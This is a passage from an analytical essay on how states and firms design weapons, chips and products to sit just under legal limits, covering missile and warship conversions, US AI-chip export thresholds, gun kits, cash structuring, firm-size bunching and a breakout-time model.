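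No treaty forbade India to build missiles, but it got round its suppliers' restrictions. In 1965 NASA had warned that the State Department would have to decide on any transfer of the Scout's technology under munitions controls, and the German help was for a space programme. The MTCR began only two years before the Agni flew. The Bulletin suggests that West Germany may even have broken it by continuing to work with India on guidance. The evidence for German guidance is circumstantial. India had not described the Agni's guidance system, and the Bulletin infers a German origin because Indian engineers had studied and developed no other system.

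Even with a proven first stage, India needed well over a decade to get from launcher to weapon, though politics caused some of the delay. It first put a satellite into orbit with the SLV-3 in 1980, nine years before the Agni's first flight. It tested the original Agni only three times before shelving the design in 1994, and the Agni missiles its forces eventually received were later models.

It is harder to say how early India intended this. The Bulletin notes that the request for an Indian version of the Scout came from Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission. But Bhabha's department also ran India's early space research, so he would have made the request whatever the rocket was for. The article's claim that no country has ever spent money on long-range rockets simply to explore space is too strong, because Japan had been building launchers for years without turning any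 into missiles. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's public statement is better evidence that India was hedging, at least by 1989. He denied that the Agni was a weapons system but said it would "afford us the option of developing the ability" to deliver non-nuclear weapons accurately at long range.

### Iran's launchers, and conversion in the other direction

Most conversions have turned missiles into satellite launchers. The Soviet rocket that put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 was a lightly modified intercontinental missile, and Elleman describes this as the general trend. *Ballistic-missile Proliferation and the Rise of Middle Eastern Space Programmes* (Sheldon, 2024), an IISS paper, reports that analysts believe Israel's Shavit launcher comes from its Jericho missile and Iran's Safir launcher from its Shahab-3 missile. Iran's larger Simorgh launcher also uses Shahab-3 engines, according to the Center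 for Strategic and International Studies. Iran therefore had medium-range missiles before it had launchers. The dispute is over whether the launchers will help it build missiles with a much longer range.

Elleman argues that the Simorgh would help very little. Its upper stages have low thrust, which suits a satellite launch. Its first stage is more than 17 metres long and weighs over 75 tonnes, making it a poor candidate for a mobile missile. Iran could turn the Simorgh into a weapon, but only with a new configuration and a full series of flight tests. He concedes that launches give Iranian engineers useful experience, but doesn't expect this to save them much time or money.

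American commanders are more concerned. Army Recognition's *Is the US right to see an intercontinental ballistic missile threat* quotes a 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton of US Strategic Command that work on launchers will "likely shorten the timeline" to an intercontinental missile. The same article estimates that a weaponised Simorgh could deliver a payload more than 3,860 kilometres away, a figure well short of the usual 5,500-kilometre minimum for an intercontinental missile. Such range estimates mean little without a stated payload. NTI's *Iran Missile Overview* credits the rocket with intercontinental range in theory, but cites Iranian reports of a payload of only about 100 kilograms, far less than the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

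The Simorgh has improved since Elleman wrote. After several failures between 2016 and 2022, it put three satellites into orbit in early 2024, according to USIP's *Iran's Ballistic Missile Program*. Sheldon is also more suspicious of Iran's motives. He calls its launchers a hedging strategy that lets engineers work on stage separation, guidance and re-entry while Iran nominally keeps to its self-imposed limit on missile range. But he thinks the space programme has since become a goal in its own right, with more advanced satellites and plans for human spaceflight.

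Elleman wrote that other governments would be right to protest if Iran began to use large solid-fuel boosters on its launchers, and by that standard they now have grounds to protest over another rocket, the Zoljanah. Solid-fuel missiles need no fuelling before launch, so an enemy has less chance to spot and destroy them on the ground. Iran unveiled the Zoljanah, a launcher with two solid-fuel stages, in February 2021. Sheldon reports that its motor is wider than that of the Sajjil, a solid-fuel missile that can reach Israel, and that Iran claims to be able to launch it from a mobile platform. The Simorgh is a poor route to a missile and the Zoljanah looks like a much better one, so whether satellite launchers in general are disguised missiles is too broad a question to have a useful answer.

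Sheldon finds that space-launch and missile technology have largely separated outside Iran and North Korea. Commercial launch companies want rockets that can be reused and can place several satellites precisely, features that are of little use in a missile. Countries that only want a satellite in orbit can buy a launch.

American export policy has moved the same way. In January 2025 the Biden administration allowed support for space launcher programmes in some countries outside the MTCR, but still refused to help with their military missiles. Van Diepen, a former senior US non-proliferation official, objects in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that Western opposition to Iranian and North Korean launchers has always depended on treating launchers and missiles as interchangeable. He expects other exporters to claim the same discretion and sell missile technology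 to their friends by labelling it launcher technology.

The Trump administration went further in August 2026. A new policy gives departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update export controls so that American firms can sell more launch technology to allies. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, by a former White House space official, welcomes the change and argues that earlier administrations turned a presumption against such exports into a flat refusal, even for close allies, while foreign competitors gained ground. The paper may well be right about sales to close allies, which add little danger. But choosing customers carefully doesn't address Van Diepen's worry about the precedent.

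### "Capable of" and "designed to be capable of"

The UN Security Council has used two wordings for Iran's missiles. Resolution 1929, adopted in 2010, forbade any activity related to ballistic missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". It expressly included launches that use ballistic missile technology, and so covered satellite launchers. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, only "called upon" Iran to refrain from such activity, and only for missiles "designed to be capable of" delivering nuclear weapons.

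The MTCR annex shows how much the choice among such phrases can change which products are covered, although the UN resolutions do not adopt its definitions. The broadest phrase, "capable of", covers equipment that is suitable for a use, even if nobody ever adapted it for that purpose. Equipment is "designed or modified" for a use if its development gave it properties that fit it for that use, even if it has other uses as well. The narrowest phrase, "specially designed", covers only equipment that has no other function.

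A capability test depends on how much a rocket can carry and how far. A design test is harder to apply because it depends on what the makers intended, but Elleman shows that physical evidence can help. He judges that the payload compartments and carrying capacity of the Shahab-3 and Khorramshahr missiles point clearly to a nuclear role. Iran's Shahab-1 and Shahab-2 are based on export versions of Soviet Scud missiles, which were built for conventional warheads. The nuclear version of the Scud-B had measurably different dimensions. Other Iranian missiles have nose cones too small for the bomb design in documents that Israel captured. On this reading, Resolution 2231 applied to some of Iran's missiles but not to the Simorgh. However, a missile judged non-nuclear by its design can still be convertible, since its owner could fit a larger nose cone later.

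Governments never agreed on whether Iran's missile tests violated Resolution 2231. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called the tests "inconsistent with" the resolution, which is weaker than alleging a breach. Iran replied that the tests did not violate it.

The stricter wording applies again. The missile clause of Resolution 2231 expired in October 2023, but in August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a provision of the nuclear deal to bring back the older UN sanctions. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* lists Resolution 1929 among the six resolutions that returned. *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (Nichols, 2025) reported on 28 September that the restored measures ban activity on missiles "capable of" delivering nuclear weapons, as well as all uranium enrichment.

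Iran considers the restored sanctions void because the United States left the deal in 2018, and Russia also calls the restoration illegal. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the UN experts assigned to monitor the sanctions. The Council had never approved the panel's members, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Iran's launchers are therefore subject to the broadest wording the UN has used for them, with no UN panel to report violations.

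### Iraq's 150-kilometre limit

Iraq faced a simpler rule and far more intrusive inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 banned Iraqi ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, along with their major parts and the plants that made them. Shorter-range missiles remained legal, so Iraq could keep its missile engineers and factories working. UN inspectors tried to make it harder to extend the range of the permitted missiles. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep missile bodies under 600 millimetres in diameter, since a wider body holds more fuel. In 1997 they barred it from using engines from certain anti-aircraft missiles in ballistic missiles.

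The Al Samoud 2 broke both rules. It was 760 millimetres wide, and its engine came from a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Iraq began testing it in 2001, and the flight data it gave inspectors in late 2002 included a flight of 183 kilometres. Iraqi officials argued that the test missiles had flown too far because they were lighter than fully equipped ones. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, consulted a panel of outside experts, who concluded from Iraq's own figures in February 2003 that both versions of the missile could exceed the limit.

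On 21 February Blix ordered Iraq to begin destroying the missiles and their warheads, launchers and engines by 1 March. Iraq started on the deadline and had destroyed about 70 missiles when the inspectors left on 18 March. The American-led invasion began two days later.

There was hardly a final step to take here, because the permitted missile and the forbidden one differed mainly in how much fuel and payload they carried. That is why inspectors had wanted to control the diameter. The overshoot is weak evidence of a plan to hit distant targets, since 33 extra kilometres add little and Iraq had handed over the data. Better evidence came after the invasion, when the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons, found designs for ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres. None had reached production, but making legal missiles had kept together the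 people who could design them.

### Warships with room for bigger guns

Japanese warships of the 1930s are the clearest cases of conversion planned in advance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy cruisers, with guns of more than 6.1 inches, and light cruisers, with guns of up to 6.1 inches, and gave each navy a separate tonnage allowance for each type. Japan had already used up its heavy cruiser allowance, so it designed the four Mogami-class ships as light cruisers, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a hull about as long as those of its heavy cruisers. The naval staff wanted the option of fitting 8-inch guns later, and the designers allowed for the change.

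Japan left out only the heavier turrets. In 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the naval treaty system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. During 1939 and 1940, dockyards replaced the five triple turrets on each ship with five twin 8-inch turrets, which took some months per ship. The navy mounted some of the old turrets on the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*.

The refit was lawful because no treaty applied by then. Fitting the original guns had also been lawful, and was pure avoidance. But Japan also committed evasion by declaring the ships at 8,500 tons when they were considerably heavier. The evidence of intent is strong because it comes from the design requirements as well as the navy's later actions. Britain and the United States did not need to see those requirements to respond to large cruisers with fifteen guns, and they built big 6-inch cruisers of their own.

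### Tenders and liners that became aircraft carriers

The treaties also capped Japan's aircraft carriers at 81,000 tons in total. The London treaty exempted naval support ships that met several conditions, including a top speed of no more than 20 knots and no equipment for landing aircraft. Between 1933 and 1935 Japan began three support ships, *Taigei*, *Tsurugizaki* and *Takasaki*, with hulls that could later take a flight deck. It called them submarine tenders or oilers, which supply other vessels at sea. It also built the seaplane tenders *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* to allow a similar conversion. To become carriers, the ships still needed a flight deck, aircraft lifts and, in some cases, suitable engines.

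Each conversion took about a year. *Takasaki* became the carrier *Zuihō* during 1940, before it had served as a tender. Work on *Taigei* lasted from December 1941 to November 1942, partly because engineers had to replace its diesel engines and an American bomber hit the ship in dock. This was too slow once the war had started. Japan lost four large carriers at Midway in June 1942, and *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* were not ready to help replace them until around the end of 1943.

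Passenger liners were a more obvious route, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was meant to close. It forbade countries to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for warlike armaments, except by stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. Such bans on preparation itself are rare. The treaty had expired by 1939, when a Japanese shipping company began the liners *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*. The navy paid 60 percent of the cost, and in return the builders included a stronger main deck, more height between decks and provision for aircraft lifts.

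No treaty was in force for Japan to get around, so the liners were purely a hedge. The subsidy is about the strongest evidence of intent there could be, because the navy was paying for features that a passenger ship didn't need. The navy took over both ships before they were finished, and they entered service in mid-1942 as the carriers *Junyō* and *Hiyō*.

### The SS-20 and its missing third stage

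The Soviet SS-20 is harder to interpret. In the 1970s the Soviet Union tested the SS-16, an intercontinental missile with three solid-fuel stages. The SS-20, in service from 1976, used the first two of those stages and could carry three warheads about 5,000 kilometres. It could reach all of Western Europe, but its range was below the 5,500 kilometres that defined an intercontinental missile in the US-Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), so the Soviet Union could build as many SS-20s as it liked. American officials worried that it might also stockpile third stages, or put complete SS-16s on SS-20 launchers.

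The SALT II treaty of 1979 did not limit the SS-20 missile itself, but it banned the parts needed to convert it into the intercontinental SS-16. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or to make its third stage, its re-entry vehicle or the device for targeting that vehicle. Both sides also promised not to convert launchers for shorter-range missiles into intercontinental launchers, or to test them for that purpose. This approach suits cases where the final step needs a distinctive part with no permitted use. It was hard to verify, because satellites can observe a flight test but can't see a third stage inside a factory.

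SALT II never came into force, though both governments said they would respect it. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of a "probable violation" for deploying SS-16s at its Plesetsk test range, on evidence it admitted was ambiguous. There is no sign that anyone converted an SS-20, so nobody knows how long conversion would have taken. The evidence that the Soviet Union planned to convert them is also weak. Reusing two proven stages saves time and money, and the SS-20 had a clear purpose of its own, which was to replace older missiles aimed at Europe and China.

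In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy the SS-20 and all their other land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could still build the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a stage that looked from the outside like one of the SS-20's. A banned missile might now have left the factory in a permitted missile's container. The treaty gave American inspectors the right to watch the gates of the plant at Votkinsk for up to 13 years and to scan what came out.

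## Products designed to fit under a legal limit

Japan's navy kept the guns of its Mogami cruisers under the treaty limit because it wanted the option of fitting bigger ones later. A company that keeps a product under a legal limit usually just wants to sell it, and may have no interest in crossing the limit, although its customers might. Companies also face many more legal limits than navies do, and for some of these, economists can estimate how many firms changed their behaviour.

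### AI chips for China, 2022 to 2024

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, many of them designed by Nvidia. In late August 2022 the US government told Nvidia and its rival AMD that they would need licences to ship certain chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A general rule followed on 7 October. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule was meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses. The bureau, which runs these controls, normally refused licences for these chips, so the licence requirement worked as a ban for Chinese buyers.

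A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Officials evidently set these thresholds to cover Nvidia's A100. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

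The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. In November 2022 it offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but a link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's clear test and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

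Link speed matters because the chips that train a large model constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly make up for a slower link by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less, or keep calculating while they do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The 2022 rule had limited link speed but not raw processing power, so good software could offset some of the rule's effect.

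In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* announced that link speed would no longer count. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, so the A800 and H800 were now covered. Export Compliance Daily reported that the bureau worried buyers would otherwise get the same power from a larger number of smaller chips. The bureau therefore added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of only 1,600 would need a licence if its density reached 5.92.

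The density test makes it expensive to fit a chip under the limit. Suppose a company designs a chip with a TPP of 4,700 and an area of 400 square millimetres. Its density is 11.75, so it needs a licence. To bring the density below 5.92, the company must spread the same performance over at least 794 square millimetres. That is about twice as much silicon, and close to the largest single chip that standard equipment can print.

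The new rule also covered weaker data-centre chips that fell below the main threshold. Sellers had to notify the bureau, which had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. This lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, above that limit. The company soon sold China the RTX 4090 D, which had a TPP of about 4,700.

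Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just below both parts of the notification tier. Link speed no longer counted, so the H20 could have the full 900 gigabytes a second, which Nvidia had reduced for the H800. The 2023 rule also did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, and the H20 had more of it than the H100. A chip running a finished model reads the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so the H20 was good for running models, though poor for training them.

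It is arguable whether all this was avoidance, since the bureau had published exact numbers and had said it did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade. The A800 still looks like avoidance, because it kept all the processing power that had made the A100 a concern. The H20 gave up about 85 percent of the H100's processing power, so the second rule achieved much more of its purpose. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, took a harder view in December 2023, saying that if a company redesigned a chip around a line in a way that let China do AI, she would control it the very next day. Yet the H20 needed no export license until April 2025, after she had left office.

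### From fixed numbers to licences, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20, previously unrestricted, needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Three months later, Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration assured Nvidia that it could ship the H20 again. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. The H20's legal status changed twice that year without any change in its design.

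In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same TPP as the H800, whose sale to China the 2023 rule had stopped.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Exports to China |
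|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
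| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into law on 15 January. The bureau now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists as examples the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set these limits to fit existing chips, whereas in 2023 Nvidia had designed a chip to fit the limit.

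Two of the conditions make it harder to repeat the H20. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China therefore could not be shipped there at all. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment, and the seller must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch.

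The rule gave the officials who issue licences a great deal of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped".

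Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China was also controlling imports. It approved the first H200 deliveries case by case in August, and most of the chips the US allowed each buyer had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

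### Renting what one may not buy

All of these limits applied to the sale of chips. Since November 2023, sellers had also needed a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies, a requirement the bureau restated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a non-Chinese company could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and rent them to Chinese customers over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built a business doing this with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips across Southeast Asia.

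The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for an American company and the supplier files the required reports. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers also needs a licence. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

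"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, which at full speed would take five months to perform 10^25 operations. Unlike the limits on single chips, this limit applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked into a unified whole, so an operator cannot avoid it just by dividing the chips between two connected buildings.

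Separate sites may still fall outside the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests that operators check whether their sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

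Smuggling is a different problem because it evades the limit rather than complying with it. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, so Taiwanese servers shipped through Malaysia would create a gap even if every sale was legal. The figures also include ordinary servers. High unit prices suggest that many of the servers contain AI chips, but trade statistics alone can't establish how many sales broke the rules. If the estimate is even roughly right, a good deal of computing power reached China without anyone having to design a chip to fit the limit.

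### Leaving the last step to the buyer

Nvidia said that buyers could not restore what it had removed from the A800. Other sellers leave out the last step because the buyer can easily do it. The US Supreme Court considered such products in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), a case about kits of parts that a buyer turns into a working gun. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires commercial sellers of firearms to be licensed, keep records and run background checks. Its definition of a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Some sellers argued that their kits were not yet firearms. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule covering many of these kits, and manufacturers, sellers and gun owners challenged it.

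The Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two. Writing for the majority, Justice Neil Gorsuch first considered whether a kit can be a "weapon". He reasoned that people often name manufactured things by their intended purpose, as when an author calls an unfinished manuscript a novel or a shopper calls a boxed set of parts a table. The Act also counts a starter gun as a weapon, although someone has to alter it before it can fire a bullet. Gorsuch then considered how much work a kit still needs. A novice had finished one in about twenty minutes, which the majority thought was no harder than converting a starter gun.

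The ruling is limited because the challengers had attacked the whole rule before the agency applied it to anyone, so the government only had to show that the Act reached some kits. Gorsuch accepted that other kits might need too much work to be covered, and left those for later cases. The factors in the agency's rule include the time, skill, equipment and expense needed to finish a kit, whereas a TPP limit is based on the product as sold.

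Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that Congress had covered only finished weapons and their finished main parts. The law's history gives him some support, because the 1938 act had covered "any part or parts" of a firearm and Congress dropped those words in 1968. But the 1968 act includes the phrase "readily be converted", which would have little effect if a seller could avoid the act by leaving out twenty minutes of work. A test like this has no number for a seller to design to, but it also leaves honest sellers unsure where the line is.

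### Passing the line, then changing the product

A maker can also meet the rule when a product is inspected and alter the product afterwards. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler set the distance between the wheels of its 2001 "mini-cruiser" so that it counted as a light truck and avoided the stricter environmental rules for passenger cars. But light trucks were subject to an import tax. By their account, Chrysler imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats and seatbelts, which turned them back into light trucks.

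Yew and colleagues may have merged two stories here. Chrysler built the American version of its PT Cruiser in Mexico, which had a free-trade agreement with the United States. The manoeuvre with the seats is well documented for Ford, which imported Transit Connect vans from Turkey. The duty was 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles and 25 percent on cargo vans. Ford shipped the vans with cheap rear seats, paid the lower rate, and removed the seats soon after the vans cleared customs.

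The courts disagreed about whether this was lawful. American customs law generally classifies goods in the condition in which they arrive, and in 2017 a trade court ruled for Ford because the vans had arrived with seats. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 2019. The lower duty applied to vehicles "principally designed" to carry people, and the judges held that this phrase allowed them to consider what Ford did with the vans after import. In 2024 Ford agreed to pay $365 million to settle. The appeals court's decision depended on the wording of one tariff category, so it doesn't make every alteration after import suspect.

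### Splitting deposits

A person can also stay under a limit by dividing one transaction into several. American banks must report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in a day, so someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000 on different days. Each deposit is lawful on its own, but splitting the money to avoid the report is a federal crime called structuring, even if the money was earned honestly. Banks must also report suspicious patterns below the limit, so a series of $9,500 deposits can attract more attention than a single deposit of $27,000.

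Whether structuring is an offence depends on the person's purpose. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a Nevada casino $160,000, took $100,000 in cash to several banks and bought a cheque for just under $10,000 at each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law the same year, and prosecutors now need to prove only that the person meant to evade the reporting requirement.

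Even so, legitimate deposits can easily look like structuring. A shop may deposit $9,000 every few days because that is what it takes in, or because its insurance covers only $10,000 of cash on the premises. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money had been obtained legally in about 90% of them. Many of those people may still have broken the law, because structuring is illegal even when the money comes from a lawful source. But the law exists mainly to expose money laundering and tax evasion, and investigators had spent much of their effort on people who had done neither.

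### Staying small

Once a French firm had 50 employees, it had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow a more demanding procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) covers French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms falls gradually as size increases, then drops sharply at 50 employees. In one year's data, roughly 400 firms had 49 employees and only about 160 had 50.

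The three economists used the shape of this drop to estimate the cost of the rules, which they found equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour for firms above the line. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP if wages were slow to fall, or 1.3 percent if wages adjusted freely. Most of the 3.4 percent loss therefore came from how wages respond, which depends more on the economists' model than on the visible gap at 50.

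### How economists estimate bunching

An excess of firms just below a legal limit is called bunching. To measure it, economists need to know how many firms would have been there without the rule. Nobody can observe that number, so they usually fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the limit, where the rule should have little effect, and extend it through the range near the limit. They estimate bunching by subtracting the curve's value just below the limit from the actual count there.

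In this invented example, the curve falls by four firms for each additional employee:

| Employees | 47 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected firms | 192 | 188 | 184 | 180 | 176 | 172 | 168 |
| Observed firms | 192 | 210 | 290 | 110 | 138 | 152 | 168 |
| Difference | 0 | +22 | +106 | −70 | −38 | −20 | 0 |

There are 22 + 106 = 128 more firms than expected at 48 and 49 employees, and 70 + 38 + 20 = 128 fewer at 50 to 52. The match suggests that about 128 firms stayed below the threshold when they would otherwise have been slightly larger. Economists often divide the excess by the expected count at the threshold, here 128/184, or about 0.7, to compare thresholds in different settings.

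In real data, some firms may avoid growing for years, so the missing ones can be spread over a wide range above the line. People also like round numbers, which can create a false peak at 50. The estimate also depends on the curve. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues showed in 2021 that economists cannot use bunching where a tax rate changes to measure how strongly people respond to taxes without assuming something about the shape of the distribution. The method needs many observations, so it is of little use for the handful of AI chips on the market or for AI models near a compute line. It also cannot identify which of the 290 firms with 49 employees are avoiding the rule, since about 184 would have been that size anyway.

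Bunching may also come from false reporting. *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) found clear bunching where an American tax credit stops rising with income, but it was concentrated among the self-employed, who report their own earnings. The French result may have the same problem. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared the staff numbers that firms declared to the tax authorities with payroll records, and found much less bunching in the payroll records. If they are right, many firms that declared 49 employees were evading the rule, and the cost to the economy was smaller than it looked, because a firm that hides its fiftieth employee has still hired that person.

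## When stopping short works, and which rules prevent it

A French firm with 49 employees can hire a fiftieth without endangering anyone, but a state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent could go on to make a weapon. Whether other governments can tolerate that stock depends largely on how long the remaining work would take and whether they could detect and stop it first.

### The breakout condition

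Let W be the total work that a restricted capability requires, s the share of it that a party can do below the line, and c the amount of work the party can do in a day. The breakout time in days is

T = (1 − s)W / c

If outsiders take D days to detect the final step and R days to respond, the line prevents the capability only if

T > D + R

In an invented example, the capability takes 1,000 units of work, the line permits 80 percent of it, and the party can do 5 units a day. The remaining 200 units take 40 days. Inspectors would notice after 20 days, and governments would need another 30 to agree on a response and carry it out, so they would be ten days too late. Any one of four changes would fix this:

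| Change | Breakout time (days) | Detection plus response (days) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 50 |
| Lower the line from 80 to 74 percent of the work | 52 | 50 |
| Cut capacity from 5 to 3.9 units a day | 51 | 50 |
| Detect the final step in 9 days | 40 | 39 |
| Respond in 19 days | 40 | 39 |

Negotiators can therefore trade one against another. If the party will not go below 4.5 units a day, its breakout time is 44.4 days, and detection within 14 days compensates for the shorter breakout time.

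This trade-off has limits. If governments need 45 days to respond, even instant detection leaves them five days late. If capacity rises to 25 units a day, a party that starts from nothing finishes in 40 days, so no line is low enough to help. That is a good reason to limit centrifuges as well as uranium, as the 2015 Iran deal did.

A limit that covers only the work already done can fail even if no one crosses it, because a state can still build its capacity to do the rest. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. Analysts took the line to mean about 240 kilograms of uranium compound enriched to 20 percent, roughly enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Over the next year Iran stayed under that figure by converting part of its stock into a form meant for reactor fuel. It had done hardly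 any more of the work needed for a bomb, but it had installed thousands more centrifuges, which increased its capacity to do the rest.

The formula assumes that doubling capacity halves the time, which is often false. Japan needed about a year to convert each of its support ships into a carrier, and more dockyards would not have finished any one ship much sooner. W can also fall as methods improve, which is a particular problem with AI.

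D is usually the most uncertain quantity, because a party can take the final step in secret. During President Trump's first term, the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University argued that inspectors would detect an open Iranian dash for a bomb within days. It considered a "sneakout" through secret plants more likely, and advised Washington to worry less about breakout timelines than about keeping inspectors' access. Inspectors have since lost that access, and the advice looks sound.

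R depends on politics as much as on logistics. From 1985 American law cut off most aid to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that it had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush kept certifying this while Pakistan was helping them fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet army had left. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, says Washington generally avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. Washington was also reluctant to act against Pakistan, but it was protecting a war effort rather than negotiations.

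### How states get round red lines

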